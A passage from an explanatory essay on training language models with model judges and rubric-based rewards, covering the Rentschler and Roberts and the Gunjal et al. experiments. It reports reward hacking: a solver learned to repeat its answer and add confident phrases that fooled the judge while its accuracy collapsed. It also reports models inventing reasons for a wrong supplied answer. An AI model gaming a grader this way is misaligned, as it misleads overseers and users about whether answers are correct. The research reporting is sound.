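In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on a similar self-check for much longer. In their controlled experiments, a judging model reads a question and a response, then answers a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". A probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11 and one of 30% gives −1.20, so training favours responses the judge is more likely to approve.

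Qwen3-4B-Base both solved school arithmetic problems and judged the solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% and closely tracked that of a model trained with the correct answers. The researchers repeated the comparison six times.

As training continued, the reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The judge rewarded this confident style even when the answer was wrong.

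Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three other models from different families, but the solver found patterns that most of the judges accepted, and its accuracy eventually collapsed too. The judges' mistakes were evidently not independent enough for averaging to remove them.

A few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly at 1%. At the earlier estimate of $333 per expert label, labeling 1% of 10,000 questions would cost $33,300. The experiment used school arithmetic, so harder subjects might need a larger share of correct answers.

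This collapse weakens the case for relying on He and colleagues' result. Checking a Countdown expression requires only a short calculation, while checking an arithmetic story problem may require solving it again. This difference could explain why only one model recovered, but He and colleagues may also have stopped before a later collapse.

### Checking qualities that an answer key misses

General questions can also test things that comparing final answers can't. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models the correct answer during training but a random wrong answer in the test. Models trained with either the answer key or the question "Is the answer correct?" often copied the wrong answer and invented reasons for it. A model trained with a question about whether the reasoning led logically to an answer avoided this and was right more than 80% of the time.

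The researchers also tried to make a model rely on a supplied text even when the text contradicted what the model had already learned. They combined rewards for matching known answers with rewards from a judge that checked whether the text supported the response.

| Training | Average on eight reading tests | Test with counterfactual texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Correct answers only | 62.1% | 61.8% |
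| Correct answers and the judge | 57.0% | 70.4% |

Training with the judge improved the behaviour it assessed but reduced ordinary accuracy. Much of the loss came from DROP, a reading test that often requires calculation, where the model scored 33.3% before any training and 24.2% with the combined method.

### Scoring a response with a rubric

A judge can also work from a rubric written for the particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this in controlled experiments at Scale AI. One way to calculate the reward is

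reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total need of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of dissolved substances). The dataset's reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The table simplifies five of the rubric's seven criteria and uses the weights from the experiments.

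| Criterion | Weight | Response A: calculates 780 mEq and gives it all | Response B: gives 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's measurements | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
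| Reward | 4.3 in total | 1.7 / 4.3 = 0.40 | 2.6 / 4.3 = 0.60 |

The safer response scores higher on the rubric, but the dangerous one still scores 0.40. If the other responses in its group averaged 0.30, GRPO would make the dangerous one more likely. But partial credit can still separate better responses from worse ones when every response is wrong.

### Rubrics compared with expert answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench and tested it on another 1,000. In these runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up weights.

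| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians improved the score by 3.1 points over reference answers alone. Rubrics written by a model did slightly better than the physicians' when the model could see reference answers, but when it couldn't, they improved the score by only 0.3 points over reference answers alone. Gunjal and colleagues call even the 0.3-point gain a significant improvement, which is hard to justify. In a separate comparison, similar rubrics written from reference answers scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so differences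 of a point or so may mean little.

The test favours rubrics to some extent because HealthBench uses rubrics. The main evaluations also used the same judge as the training, GPT-4o-mini, so a model could score better by writing in a style that this judge marks highly. The researchers addressed this partly by training another model on science questions and testing it on GPQA Diamond, which has fixed answers. Training with rubrics improved its accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over training with a judge's marks alone. That gain is smaller than the 31% they report for HealthBench, but it can't be explained by a judge favouring a style of writing.

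### Where the experts' work goes

The best rubrics in these experiments still depended on experts or reference answers, but rubrics let a developer consult experts less often. Once a physician has written a rubric, a model can apply it to thousands of responses, instead of a physician having to compare the responses two at a time. The training runs generated 16 responses each time they used a question, which added up to far more than experts could mark by hand.

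The expert then has to anticipate mistakes instead of recognising them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing a model's warnings about common mistakes did not change the score. They suspect that the warnings were too general and that writing good ones requires human experience. If so, writing rubrics may require human experts for longer than solving the original problems does.

Research in 2026 continued to combine experts with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the gap between solving and checking to tasks that have no formal check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues,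 2026), written for a workshop at a conference on AI in finance, proposes using subject experts' guidance to reward AI agents.

Developers are extending these methods to professional work by buying rubrics and graded task environments, but their spending doesn't measure how much the models improve. The results are also harder to verify than in mathematics. Another mathematician can rerun a Lean proof and get the same verdict, while two physicians applying the same HealthBench criterion often disagree. A model's score on such a rubric therefore depends partly on whose judgement the rubric and the grader reflect.
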